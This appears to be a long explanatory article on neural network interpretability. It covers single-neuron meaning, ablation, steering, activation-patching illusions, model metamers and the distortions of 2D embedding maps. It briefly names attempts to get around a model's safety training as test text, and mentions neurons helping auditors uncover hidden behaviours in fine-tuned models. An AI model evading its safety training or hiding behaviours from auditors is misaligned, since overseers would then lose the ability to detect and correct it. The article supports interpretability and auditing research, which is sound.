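The newer results could depend on the choice of text, as the apparent meaning of the BERT neuron did. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) argues that this matters especially for safety, because people want interpretability to warn them about behaviour they haven't seen yet. A description that works on familiar text may add little to what a person would learn by reading the prompt.

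The post suggests harder kinds of text, including patterns the model must learn from the prompt itself, nonsense, odd tokens known to cause strange behaviour, system prompts, and attempts to get around a model's safety training. A neuron with one mode on ordinary web pages could have another on these. The Colorado neuron's rare tornado mode shows that secondary roles exist, and it could easily go unnoticed in a dataset with no weather reports.

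This gap in the evidence does not show that the neurons have more than one function. Tigges and colleagues searched 10 billion tokens, far more text than the BERT study used, so they are less likely to have missed a common second function. But a larger sample of ordinary text is still a poor substitute for text chosen to be unusual.

### What counts as one concept

The studies from late 2026 agree that neurons are easier to interpret than most researchers had thought, but they count different things.

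| Study | What counts as having one job | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cammarata | A pole has one main theme, possibly with related offshoots | About 90% of poles |
| Tigges and colleagues | One mode of a neuron matters far more than any other | Most neurons |
| Shone and Dunlap | A neuron doesn't add two unrelated concepts at once | About 99% or more of sampled cases |

The "John" neuron would pass Shone and Dunlap's test but might fail one based on the topics that make it fire. The "iy" neuron passes if "do it yourself" counts as an offshoot of its main function and fails if it counts as a second function. Cammarata gives the example of similar idioms in two languages, which one person would count as one concept and another as two. The median score of 0 from 2023 used a different criterion, whether a rater could form a hypothesis at all, and came from a different model. The change from 1.7%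 to 90% therefore does not measure how much neurons or tools improved.

In IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026), Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, objects that Cammarata stretches the word "readable" too far. Other critics think the results matter little even if they are correct. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that anyone understands less than 0.01% of a leading model's inner workings. His estimate is compatible with the 90% figure, since a person can know what most words in a language mean without having read any of its books. Cammarata agrees that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

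Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects superposition in the residual stream but not in the neurons. Every layer writes to the same residual stream, so the stream has to hold far more than any one layer of neurons. For example, 60 layers of 20,000 neurons would add 1.2 million different lists w to a stream of perhaps 5,000 numbers, and these can't all be at right angles to each other. Linsefors argues that if the neurons used superposition as well, the interference would cause too much noise, and correcting the errors probably wouldn't be worthwhile. On this view, the toy network with 400 features is a fair model of the residual stream, but it was a mistake to apply it to neurons.

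inneratom-ai plans to test the 90% directly, by having neurons labelled. The result would be most useful if the raters also judged random directions without knowing which were which, and settled beforehand whether two Johns are one concept.

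## Whether the network uses the neurons that look meaningful

Cammarata thinks most neurons have one clear job, but a neuron can have one and still make no difference to the network's output. Pictures of a neuron show what activates it, but to learn what it does, researchers have to change its activation and see how the output changes.

### Switching a neuron off

The simplest such change is ablation, which fixes a neuron's activation at the same value for every input. The researcher runs the test data through the altered network and compares its accuracy with the original's. The value is usually zero or the neuron's average activation. In a network that classifies small photographs, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) found that setting neurons to their averages reduced accuracy more than setting them to zero (*On the importance of single directions for generalization*). One plausible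 reason is that many neurons output zero for most images, so setting them to zero changes little. Arora and colleagues mainly use averages for language models, because zeros may produce activations unlike any the model normally has.

Ablating neurons one at a time can miss ones that matter. Suppose neurons P and Q both output 1 for a dog and 0 for anything else, and the network answers "dog" when their sum is above 0.5. Switching off either one leaves a sum of 1 for a dog, so the network still answers "dog". Neither neuron would seem to matter, although the network can't recognise a dog with both switched off.

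In language models, other parts can also step in. McGrath and colleagues (2023) found that later components that normally do little on a task can become active when someone switches off an earlier one, as Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) note in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*

### Selective units and overall accuracy

Morcos and colleagues used ablation to test whether units that respond mainly to one class matter more than other units. They measured selectivity with the score based on average activations, which was high for the butterfly unit. They then switched off units one at a time and recorded how much the network's error on test images rose.

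In a network for handwritten digits, a unit's selectivity had almost no relation to the damage done by removing it (a rank correlation of 0.095). In a network that sorted small photographs into ten classes, removing the more selective units tended to do less damage (−0.428). In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, selective units were no more important than others. Morcos and colleagues warned that studying highly selective units, or finding the inputs that most excite single units, "may be misleading".

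They also trained 200 networks of the same design on the small photographs. Removing units reduced performance less in the five networks that did best on new images than in the five that did worst. The networks people most want to understand may therefore depend least on any single unit.

The negative correlation is weaker evidence against pictures than it seems, because nearly all of it came from the early layers. An edge detector that helps with every class has low class selectivity, but its picture can be clear. Morcos and colleagues acknowledge that they measured selectivity for classes, not features such as edges. Redundancy may also have affected the result. Amjad and colleagues (2018) confirmed the correlation when they removed single units, but selectivity appeared mildly beneficial when they removed many units together, according to Leavitt and Morcos.

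### What an average hides

In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) measured accuracy on each class separately. One of their networks was an AlexNet that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of place. When they removed a fifth-layer unit whose top examples show beds, overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points for youth hostels and by 15 for bedrooms. With 365 equally common classes, a loss of 23 points in one class lowers the average by 0.06 points.

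Removing a waterfall unit lowered the score for the waterfall class by 50 points. For more than half of the units in that layer, removing the unit lowered the score for at least one class by more than 10 points.

Choosing the worst-hit class out of 365 exaggerates the damage, because some class will do worse by chance. Suppose removing a unit changed whether 4% of answers were right, at random and equally often in each direction. With 200 test images per class, the worst-hit class would still lose about 4 points. However, Zhou and colleagues found that removing random directions did less damage to the worst-hit class than removing single units. They also found that removing more selective units did more damage to individual classes. This is compatible with the result of Morcos and colleagues, which concerned the average over all classes.

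Another of their tests measures how well a unit's responses predict its use. A simple program was trained on three networks to predict which class removing a unit would harm most, based on how strongly the unit responds to each class or labelled concept. It was right for 38 to 39% of the units in two other networks. That is far better than guessing among 365 classes, and some of the errors may be near misses, such as "bedroom" instead of "youth hostel". But the program was still wrong for most units, even though it had much more information than a picture contains.

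Classes also depend on groups of units. Removing the five most important units for a class lowered accuracy on that class by about 28 points on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40, while removing random units made almost no difference. *Network Dissection*'s successor, *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020), found units that match objects such as trees in both a scene classifier and a network that generates scenes, although neither had learned from labelled trees. As *GAN Dissection* (2018) removed more tree units from a generator of church scenes, trees disappeared from the images while the buildings remained.

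Not every unit has a role like this. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) found that some units matter for most classes, some for particular classes, and some not at all.

### Networks trained to be less selective

Ablation shows what happens when a network loses a unit that was present throughout its training. It can't show whether the network needed to learn selective units in the first place. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, therefore changed the quantity that training tries to minimise:

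loss = classification error − α × average selectivity

A negative α makes training reduce selectivity, and a positive one makes training increase it.

| Network and images | Selectivity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, 200 classes of small photographs | Reduced | Up by more than 2% at best |
| ResNet20, ten classes | Reduced 2.5 times | No change |
| ResNet20, ten classes | Reduced about 20 times | Down by about 2% |
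| All networks tested | Increased | Down significantly |

Leavitt and Morcos also checked whether the networks had moved their selectivity from single units to mixtures of units, and found that it mostly fell there too. So image networks can classify well with very little class selectivity.

An ordinary network may still use its selective units. Someone could probably train the place classifier to recognise bedrooms without a bed unit, but the one that Zhou and colleagues studied did much worse without it. The penalty is on selectivity for classes, so units could still have clear roles, such as detecting an edge or a texture that is equally common in every class.

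Later results suggest that the value of selectivity depends on the type of image change and the stage of training. In a follow-up, Leavitt and Morcos found that less selective networks were more robust to natural corruptions of images but less robust to adversarial changes. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) found that selective neurons matter for learning during the first few passes through the training data. Some selective neurons in a trained network may therefore affect its answers less than they affected its training.

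### A grammar task in a language model

Arora and colleagues looked for a group of neurons that controls one behaviour of the language model Llama 3.1 8B. After "The parents", the model should prefer "are" to "is". The score m is the model's preference for the right verb over the wrong one. A good group should be able to do the task when all other neurons are fixed at their averages, and the other neurons should fail without it:

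faithfulness = (m(group alone) − m(none)) / (m(all) − m(none))

completeness = (m(all except the group) − m(none)) / (m(all) − m(none))

Here m(none) is the score with every neuron fixed at its average. Despite the name, lower completeness is better. Suppose the full model's score is 4, the group alone gives 3.8, the other neurons give 0.2, and m(none) is 0. Faithfulness is then 0.95 and completeness is 0.05, close to the ideal values of 1 and 0.

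The completeness score helps reveal redundancy. In the example with two dog neurons, P alone would look faithful, but Q would still detect dogs after P was removed, so the completeness score would be far from 0.

Arora and colleagues chose the group by estimating each neuron's effect on m from how much its activation changes between "The parents" and "The parent", and how sensitive m is to that change. A group of about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect values on both measures. But a neuron counts twice if it is included at two positions in a sentence, and the test used only four simple sentence patterns, so the result doesn't show that 200 neurons contain the model's grammar.

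This method selects neurons for their effect, regardless of what their top examples look like. It shows that a small number of neurons can perform the task, but not that a person would find those neurons meaningful. In a second task, the model has to name the capital of the state that contains a given city. Here, small sets of neurons represent individual steps a person can recognize, such as getting from the city to the state, and changing their activations changed the model's answer.

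### Steering with neurons

By contrast, Shone and Dunlap first chose neurons for their apparent meaning and then tested their effect. Steering a language model means adding a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to the residual stream to push the model towards some behaviour. Researchers usually get the vector by training it or by computing it from examples. But each neuron already has a list of numbers, w, that it adds to the stream, so w can serve as a steering vector without further training.

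Neurons were selected using the passages that activate them, automated descriptions, and the words that the J-lens associates with w. These neurons steered open models about as well as trained methods did. They detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in models that had been given extra training.

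This is the best evidence so far that a neuron's apparent meaning can predict its effect. But the selection already used the J-lens, which gives information about a neuron's output that pictures and top examples don't. The weaker results for detection fit the earlier finding that neurons often fire on inputs their descriptions don't cover.

Steering with a direction can also work without showing what the network normally uses that direction for. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained one steering vector that produces four different behaviours, depending on its strength. The vector would seem to stand for only one thing if a researcher tried only one strength. Hewitt also trained two vectors that each steer towards a different task, but whose sum steers towards a third, unrelated task.

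One could object that Hewitt's vectors are unnatural, because they were trained to produce exactly this behaviour. Hewitt replies that vectors from sparse autoencoders or from averages of activations are no more natural. This is a fair warning about steering vectors in general, but it applies less to the neurons in Shone and Dunlap's study, because the model's own training produced those neurons' lists w. Their results would still be more convincing if the neurons had the same effect at several strengths.

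### Replacing activations along a direction

Activation patching is a more precise causal test than switching a neuron off, because it replaces an activation with the value it has on another input. Suppose a researcher runs a model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and saves one component's activations. The researcher then runs the model on "The Colosseum is in", replacing that component's activations with the saved ones. If the model outputs "Paris", the component seems to carry information about the landmark's location.

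The researcher can also patch a single direction v and leave everything else unchanged:

patched activations = a + (p′ − p)v

where a is the component's activations on the present input, p is its activation along v, and p′ is the activation along v on the other input. Makelov, Lange and Nanda showed that this can give a misleading result. Their simplest example is a network that copies a number x through three neurons:

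H1 = x, H2 = 0, H3 = x, output = 0 × H1 + 2 × H2 + 1 × H3

The output doesn't depend on H1. It would change if H2 changed, but H2 is zero for every input. Only H3 carries the input number to the output. The table shows what happens when the input is 1 and a researcher patches in activations from an input of 5.

| What the researcher replaces | H1 | H2 | H3 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
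| H1 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| H2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| H1 and H2 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| H3 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| The direction halfway between H1 and H2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

The last row gives the same output as patching H3, although neither H1 nor H2 normally contributes anything. H1 and H2 each have a weight of about 0.71 in the direction. The activation along the direction is 0.71 for an input of 1 and 3.54 for an input of 5. The patch multiplies the difference, 2.83, by the weights, which adds 2 to each neuron. The difference comes from H1, which varies with the input, and the patch changes the output by adding it to H2.

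Pictures would make the mistake harder to notice. Since H2 is always zero, the inputs that most excite the direction are the ones that most excite H1. The top examples would show a clear pattern and the patch would change the output as expected, but the two results would have unrelated causes.

Makelov and colleagues found similar directions in GPT-2, an older language model. They used a task in which a sentence introduces Mary and John and breaks off just as John gives something to someone, so the model should continue with "Mary". They searched for directions that change the answer and found one in an MLP layer. The direction seemed to represent the order of the names, although earlier work had shown that this layer contributes almost nothing to the task. They expect such directions to be common in the layers between any two parts of a model that pass information to each other. Changing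 a stored fact can work in the same way, which may explain why edits to a model's weights succeed even in layers that don't seem to hold the fact.

They don't reject patching altogether. For the same task, they found a direction in the residual stream that also represents the order of the names, and confirmed with further experiments that the model uses it.

### Illusion or ordinary geometry

Makelov and colleagues call these results an interpretability illusion. To detect it, they split a direction into two parts, only one of which affects the output of the next weights. If patching that part alone has much less effect than patching the whole direction, they count the direction as illusory.

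In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object that this test can reject a good direction. In the copying network, H3 is clearly the right direction, and patching it gives 5. Patching only the part of H3's direction that the output responds to, (0, 0.4, 0.2), gives 1.8, so by this test H3 is largely an illusion. The same calculation gives 2.6 for the direction between H1 and H2, so the test ranks the wrong direction above the right one.

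These numbers depend on a choice of scale. The patching formula assumes that v has length 1, but (0, 0.4, 0.2) has length about 0.45. Wu and colleagues note that the original code rescales v, and they say this makes the discrepancy larger. In this network, rescaling removes the discrepancy, because both directions then give 5. H3 then passes the test, but so does the wrong direction. That may be because the network is so small and its output responds to only one direction.

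Wu and colleagues' broader argument doesn't depend on the scale. A layer's activations vary with the input in many ways, and training doesn't prevent some of that variation from being in directions that later weights ignore. Directions that represent something real will therefore usually have an ignored part too. They conclude that Makelov and colleagues have discovered a fact about the geometry of networks and are wrong to call it an illusion.

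They also doubt the evidence from GPT-2. Patching the directions in MLP layers changed the answer to the intended name in at most 4.2% of cases, although GPT-2 gets 91.6% of these sentences right. In their own work on another model, similar patches succeed about 85% of the time. Makelov and colleagues measured how much a patch narrows the gap between the two names' scores, which can shrink a lot without changing the answer. Few researchers would trust a patch that works 4% of the time, so this is a strong criticism of the claim that such directions would fool them in practice.

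The copying network is still a good reason for caution. H2 can change the output, so a person who wants to control the network could use it. But H2 is zero on every input, so the network never uses it to copy a number. A researcher can discover this by replacing H1 and H2 completely, which has no effect, or by checking whether the patch gives any neuron a value it never has on real inputs. An unusual combination of values is not enough to reject a patch, because patching H3 also produces one, with H1 at 1 and H3 at 5.

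Patching one neuron at a time avoids this error, as the rows for H1 and H2 show, but it can still make a neuron look more important than it is. Makelov and colleagues point out that the same effect can come from two directions that normally cancel each other out. Two neurons can also cancel out in this way. If one always adds 3 to the score for "dog" and the other always subtracts 3, switching off the first lowers the score by 3, even though the pair normally contributes nothing.

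## Layers that treat as the same what people see as different

A network can depend on a layer that distinguishes between inputs very differently from the way people do. The caption "this layer detects objects" implies that the layer's activations change when a car replaces a dog, and stay much the same when the dog turns its head. Top examples and feature visualisations don't test this, because they show what activates units strongly, not which differences the layer ignores. A better test is to look for two inputs that no person would confuse but that produce the same activations in the layer.

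### A layer that only adds

Suppose a layer has a single neuron that outputs x + y for a two-pixel image (x, y), with 0 for black and 1 for white as before. The neuron outputs 1 for (1, 0), which is bright on the left, for (0, 1), which is bright on the right, and for (0.5, 0.5), which is an even grey. A difference between inputs that doesn't change a layer's activations, like the differences between these images, is called an invariance.

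Some invariances are useful. A dog is still a dog in different light, and a word is still the same word in another voice, so a good recogniser should ignore these differences at some point.

Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks*, give a formula for the number of independent ways to change an input slightly without changing a layer's activations:

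d − r

where d is the number of values in the input and r is the number of independent small changes that do affect the activations (the rank of the layer's Jacobian matrix). For the adding layer this is 2 − 1 = 1, which corresponds to brightening one pixel and darkening the other equally. A layer of 1,000 neurons can respond to at most 1,000 independent changes, so for a colour photograph with 150,528 values it ignores at least 149,528 others.

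A ReLU can make a layer treat even more inputs as the same. If the neuron outputs ReLU(x + y − 1.5), then (1, 0), (0, 1) and a completely black image all give 0, and small changes to any of them don't affect the output. Any layer with fewer outputs than inputs must ignore some differences between its inputs, so the important question is whether people would ignore them too.

### Making a model metamer

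Vision scientists call stimuli "metamers" when they differ physically but look identical, such as two mixtures of wavelengths that people see as the same colour. A model metamer is a synthetic input that gives a layer nearly the same activations as a chosen natural input. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) made model metamers for networks that process images or sounds and tested whether people could recognise them.

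Like Mahendran and Vedaldi's search, theirs adjusted random noise until the layer's activations matched those for a chosen photograph or sound clip. It took 24,000 steps and used no regulariser, so nothing pushed the result to look natural.

The adding layer shows why the result may look nothing like the original. Suppose the natural image is (1, 0), which gives 1, and the noise is (0.3, 0.5), which gives 0.8. The gradient is the same for both pixels, so the search brightens them equally and stops at (0.4, 0.6), where they still differ by 0.2, as they did in the noise. The layer's output now matches its output for the natural image, but the new image is brighter on the right instead of the left.

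The search for a metamer can also fail, so Feather and colleagues kept one only if it passed two checks. The first compared the match with a null distribution from a million random pairs of natural inputs, using three different measures, because the activations for two unrelated photographs may already be correlated. The second required the network to give the metamer the same label as the original. Very few metamers passed the first check and failed the second.

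### Why later layers match too

In a feedforward network, each layer receives only the output of the layer before it. If f(x) is one layer's activations for input x, the activations of any later layer are g(f(x)) for some function g. When f(x) = f(x′), g(f(x)) = g(f(x′)) too, so two inputs that match at one layer match at every later layer, including the output. An input's set of metamers, the inputs that match it at a given layer, can therefore only stay the same or grow from layer to layer.

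Images that match at one layer can still differ at earlier layers. The images (1, 0) and (0.4, 0.6) match at the adding layer, but a layer before it could still distinguish them. Images can also differ at later layers if a connection bypasses the matched layer. If a later layer receives both x + y and a separate copy of x, the copy is 1 for the first image and 0.4 for the second. Many modern networks contain such bypasses, so Feather and colleagues made metamers only at points where all the branches have joined.

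Real matches are also approximate, and later layers could in principle magnify a small error. The check on the final label guards against this.

### What people recognised

The image experiments used 400 photographs, 25 from each of 16 categories such as bear, bottle and truck. Participants saw a photograph or a metamer for 300 milliseconds, then a noise pattern, and then clicked on one of 16 icons. Random guessing would be right 6.25% of the time. In one experiment, 22 people judged metamers from five standard networks. Another had 21 people judge metamers from five networks trained on larger datasets.

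People recognised metamers from early layers well, and these usually resembled the original photographs. Recognition declined from the early to the late layers in all ten networks and was near chance at the latest ones, where many metamers looked like noise. In laboratory tests with the same task, people had recognised about 89% of natural photographs. People's errors on the late metamers had no reliable pattern. For example, they didn't consistently mistake bears for dogs.

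The new result is people's failure to recognise the networks' metamers. The networks themselves recognised them about as well as the original photographs, but that follows from the procedure, which matches the activations and discards metamers with a different label.

In a hearing test, 20 people listened to two-second clips and chose the word in the middle from a list of 793, so guessing would be right about 0.13% of the time. The metamers came from two networks trained to recognise words. Recognition again dropped sharply for metamers from the late layers, which sounded like noise.

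This test is lenient, since a metamer can look odd and still pass if a person can name its category. Feather and colleagues didn't require metamers to be indistinguishable from the originals, because people can tell two images apart by any visible difference, even one that is irrelevant to naming the object.

### What training changes

One possible cause is training on labels, which rewards a network for discarding everything except the category. Feather and colleagues therefore tested four networks trained without labels to give similar activations to different crops of the same photograph. Some of them had more recognisable metamers in the middle layers, but people still recognised metamers from the final layers at close to chance. Training on images with altered textures, which makes a network rely more on shape, didn't help either.

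People recognised late-layer metamers from all five adversarially trained image networks significantly better than those from ordinary networks. Training with random changes of the same size did not help. But people still recognised the late-layer metamers less well than natural photographs, and because they chose from only 16 categories, they could score above chance even on badly distorted images.

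Resistance to adversarial changes doesn't seem to explain how recognisable a network's metamers are. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation between resistance and recognisability was not significant (0.31). Two modified versions of AlexNet were equally resistant, but the one that filters out fine detail before shrinking its grids of activations had much more recognisable metamers from its middle layers.

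Feather and colleagues also gave each network's metamers to all the other networks. Like people, the other networks generally failed to recognise late-layer metamers from an ordinary ResNet-50. Across the metamers from 219 layers of different networks, other networks also recognised most of those that people recognised. Many invariances are therefore specific to one network, and the task can't require them, since other networks do it without them. Adversarial training seems to remove some of these invariances.

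Each person might have peculiar invariances too. If so, the results would reveal a property that recognition systems share, not a difference between networks and people. Nobody can test this by making metamers for one person's brain in the same way, because the method requires access to all the activations. Feather and colleagues reply that changes to training and design greatly reduced the peculiar invariances in networks, so a recognition system doesn't need to have so many. That is a reasonable argument about networks, but it leaves open whether people have peculiar invariances.

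### What a caption about a layer can claim

Suppose the two pixels show lamps, and in every photograph in a dataset either both lamps are off or only the left one is on. A network has to detect whether the left lamp is on. It can do this with perfect accuracy from the adding layer's output, and all the layer's top examples have the left lamp on. A researcher would naturally call the layer a left-lamp detector, but it gives the same output when only the right lamp is on, a case that appears in none of the photographs.

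In the same way, a late layer can separate photographs of dogs from photographs of cars without using most of what people use to recognise a dog. The metamers match all of a layer's activations at once, so a unit captioned "dog" in the matched layer is about as active for the noise as for the photograph of a dog. The caption "This layer's activations separate photographs by object" would be accurate, but "This layer detects objects" is accurate only if the reader takes it to mean nothing more than that.

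Passing the test would not justify the stronger caption. A layer that copies its input unchanged would pass, because its only metamer is the original image, which people would recognise, but the layer detects nothing. Metamers also show the limits of comparing natural and synthetic images layer by layer, because a metamer that looks like noise passes that check from the matched layer onwards.

One reason for the gap, Feather and colleagues suggest, may be that the brain separates information without discarding it. In the two-pixel example, a layer that outputs both x + y and x − y keeps (1, 0) and (0, 1) distinct, and a later layer can still use the sum and ignore the difference. Training a network on several tasks at once might encourage this, since each task needs different information.

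### Inputs that no camera would produce

A critic can object that noise-like inputs do not occur in ordinary use. Networks and people often agree on natural images and sounds, as Feather and colleagues acknowledge, and training does little to determine how a network behaves on other inputs. Ono, Yamashita and colleagues (2026), in *Family-Constrained Metamers Reveal Symmetric and Antisymmetric Organization of Visual Encoding Models*, warn that metamers made from noise may test behaviour unlike the network's behaviour on ordinary inputs.

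The objection is good if a researcher only wants to know how a layer sorts ordinary photographs. It is weaker if the caption is meant to describe what the layer responds to, because it should then remain correct when the photographs change, as in the example with the lamps.

Milder cases also occur among real images. *Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024) searched two large image collections for pairs that CLIP, which matches images with text, represents almost identically (cosine similarity above 0.95) but that DINOv2, which learned from images alone, represents quite differently (below 0.6). A benchmark of such pairs covers nine kinds of difference, including the direction an object faces, the number of objects and the viewpoint. People can easily see many of these differences. These cases are milder because CLIP's representations of the two images are not fully identical, and because confusing two objects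 with three is a much smaller error than confusing a dog with noise.

A newer method, *un²CLIP* (2025), retrained several versions of CLIP and improved their average score on these pairs. Because the benchmark consists of pairs that the original CLIP confused, the retrained versions may have blind spots of their own that it doesn't cover.

An input can also look ordinary but have the activations of something else, so a normal appearance doesn't guarantee that a network represents the input normally. *Are Vision Transformer Representations Semantically Meaningful?* (2025) studied vision transformers for medical images and made unnoticeable changes to one image until its representation matched that of a very different one. Such changes are unlikely to occur by chance.

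Synthetic inputs are also useful because natural ones may not separate competing explanations. *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives* (2026) compared six networks of the same design, trained on different tasks, with 864 people's judgements of how different two faces looked. Because different networks often make the same predictions for randomly chosen faces, the researchers added pairs of faces optimised to make the networks disagree.

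### How the search affects the result

The second objection is that metamers look like noise because of how researchers make them. Early work by Mahendran and Vedaldi gives this some support. They concluded from regularised reconstructions that all the convolutional layers keep a photographically faithful, though increasingly fuzzy, representation.

Nanda, Majumdar and colleagues (2021), in *Do Invariances in Deep Neural Networks Align with Human Perception?*, compared three ways of making metamers for the second-to-last layer. One used no regulariser, one favoured natural-looking images, and one pushed the image to look as different as possible from the original photograph. They used LPIPS, a program that estimates how different two images look to people, to count how often the metamer looked more like the photograph than like the noise it started from.

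| Network | No regulariser | Favouring natural images | Pushing away from the photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, small photographs, ordinary training | 0% | 21% | 1% |
| The same, adversarial training | 63% | 79% | 0.3% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet, ordinary training | 0% | 16% | 0% |
| The same, adversarial training | 51% | 46% | 14% |

The choice of search clearly changes the result, but the exact percentages aren't reliable. People also judged the metamers made without a regulariser. They chose the photograph 99.5% of the time for the adversarially trained ResNet-50, far above the LPIPS figure, but only 5% of the time for the ordinary ResNet-50. Nobody judged the images in the last column. LPIPS both guided the search for those images and scored them, so the low scores there are partly a result of the method.

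Nanda and colleagues recommend using no regulariser when comparing networks. In tests with people, they also found that the benefit of adversarial training depends on the network's design. On small photographs, people matched metamers to the original 96% of the time for an adversarially trained ResNet-18 but 39% of the time for a similarly trained VGG16.

Feather and colleagues tried Mahendran and Vedaldi's regulariser on AlexNet. It made the metamers easier to recognise, though not as much as adversarial training did, and they were still much harder to recognise than photographs. The regulariser also made the activations match less closely. At its strongest setting, only 2 of 400 metamers from the first layer passed the checks.

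If a noisy image and a photograph produce the same activations in a layer, the layer discards the difference between them, however the researcher found the noisy image. Using a regulariser can help the researcher find a more natural-looking match, but the noisy image still matches. Mahendran and Vedaldi could recover recognisable photographs, possibly because few natural-looking images match a layer's activations, even if a vast number of unnatural ones do.

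The search matters more when researchers ask how large a network's invariances are, or which of two networks is closer to human perception, because no search samples all of a layer's metamers evenly. A search may also find unrecognisable metamers more easily in one network than in another.

The same problem affects studies of single units. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) looked for images that change as much as possible without changing a unit's response. For output units of a vision transformer, the images were much less interpretable when the method maximised the change in pixels than when it maximised the change in a middle or late layer.

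### Metamers shared by several networks

If many invariances are specific to one network, an image that matches several networks at once should avoid most of them. Lukas, Mueller and colleagues tested this in *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) by running the search for ten steps on one network, then ten on the next, and so on. They used layers 20%, 50% and 80% of the way through each network.

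Metamers from four convolutional networks, the older type of image network, stayed recognisable even at the latest of these layers, as did those from three adversarially trained convolutional networks. Metamers from four ordinary transformers did not. Four adversarially trained transformers produced images that looked natural but that other networks recognised poorly.

In this study, the recognition tests were run on other networks, about 25 in most tests. Their results had matched people's well in the earlier study, but that study used metamers made from single networks, so the match may not hold here. This study also didn't test the final layers, where Feather and colleagues found the worst results.

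Part of the improvement arises because each added network leaves fewer ways for the metamer to differ from the photograph, whether or not the networks have the same invariances as people. For example, if one layer computes x + y and another computes x + 2y, the only image that matches (1, 0) in both is (1, 0) itself. The failure of the four ordinary transformers suggests that this effect isn't the whole explanation. A shared metamer also doesn't much help someone writing a caption for one network, because that network still has its own invariances.

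Ono and colleagues measured how far networks in the same family share invariances. They combined 80 networks from 15 families with models that predict activity in two visual areas of the brain, and made 9,000 metamers that each preserved the predictions of one family. On a scale where 0 means identical predictions and 1 is the typical difference between two unrelated images, the average error was 0.09 within a family and 0.41 for other families. The low error within families is expected because the search for metamers used those same networks. The error of 0.41 suggests that different families share some invariances but far from all. The study didn't test these images on people, so it doesn't show whether people share the invariances.

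### Asking people during the search

All these methods find what a network ignores and then test whether people, or other networks, ignore it too. Kamao, Ono and colleagues (2026), in *MAME*, used people's answers to guide the search. They started from a photograph and changed it along directions taken from one layer of an adversarially trained ResNet-50, using a summary of the layer's activations that captures texture. A participant saw the original and the changed image in random order, then one of them again, and said which it was. The program made the change smaller after two correct answers in a row and larger after a mistake. Each of the eight participants did 1,350 trials to estimate how large a change had to be before they noticed it.

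Kamao and colleagues found that image changes based on the first layer had to be larger for people to notice them than changes based on two deeper layers. This was true on all four measures of image difference. They conclude that the first layer matches human perception less well than the deeper two. This seems to contradict Feather and colleagues, who found the worst match in late layers.

The two results are compatible because they concern opposite errors. Feather and colleagues tested whether a layer ignores things that people notice, while Kamao and colleagues tested whether it responds to things that people miss. A layer that copies the image unchanged ignores nothing that people notice, but it also responds to a brightness change of one part in a thousand, which nobody can see. An early layer can therefore have recognisable metamers and still respond to many differences that people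 miss.

The evidence for the second error is more limited. Kamao and colleagues tested only three directions per layer, and the images appeared 4 to 12 degrees away from where participants were looking. They also used the same directions for every photograph, which they acknowledge may suit early layers less well if what people notice there depends more on the image.

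## What two-dimensional maps and other summaries of a layer distort

A layer outputs hundreds or thousands of numbers for each input. To make sense of them, researchers plot inputs as dots on a flat map, score how similar the layer is to other layers, or translate its activations into words. All these summaries lose information, and people can easily mistake a side effect of the summary for a property of the layer.

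### Ten classes on a flat page

Suppose a layer separates ten digits so that the average activations for any two are the same distance apart. Three equally distant points form a triangle, which fits on a page. Four form a pyramid, which needs three dimensions, and ten need nine. A flat map therefore has to place some digits closer together than others. If it puts the ten averages evenly around a circle, opposite digits are more than three times as far apart as neighbouring ones. If 3 and 8 happen to be neighbours, a viewer might conclude that the network treats them as especially similar, even though all pairs are equally far apart in the layer.

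The problem gets worse with more points. If n points on a page are all at least a distance d apart, two of them must be at least (√n − 1)d apart, because discs of width d around the points can't overlap. So if 10,000 points are equally far apart in the original space, the largest distance between them on the map is at least 99 times the smallest.

Chari and Pachter (2023), in *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, criticise maps of cells based on gene activity. They state that keeping all distances among 10,000 cells accurate to within 20% would take at least 1,842 dimensions. That number is 8 ln(n)/ε² for n = 10,000 and ε = 0.2, and the formula gives enough dimensions for any set of points. The figure of 1,842 is better read as a worst case than as a minimum, because points that lie close to a plane need only two dimensions.

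### How t-SNE and UMAP choose what to keep

The most popular methods, t-SNE and UMAP, give up on most distances and try to keep near neighbours together. For each point i, t-SNE gives every other point j a similarity proportional to

exp(−d² / 2σᵢ²)

where d is the distance between the two points in the layer and σᵢ is a width that the method sets separately for each point. A setting called perplexity, typically between 5 and 50, determines roughly how many neighbours count as close. The method then moves the dots on the map until their similarities there match those in the layer as well as possible. In effect, neighbours attract each other and all dots repel each other.

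UMAP links each point to its nearest neighbours and places linked points close together on the map. *Reviewer #2* (2025) found that the two methods differ mainly in how they lay out the points, not in how they model the neighbours.

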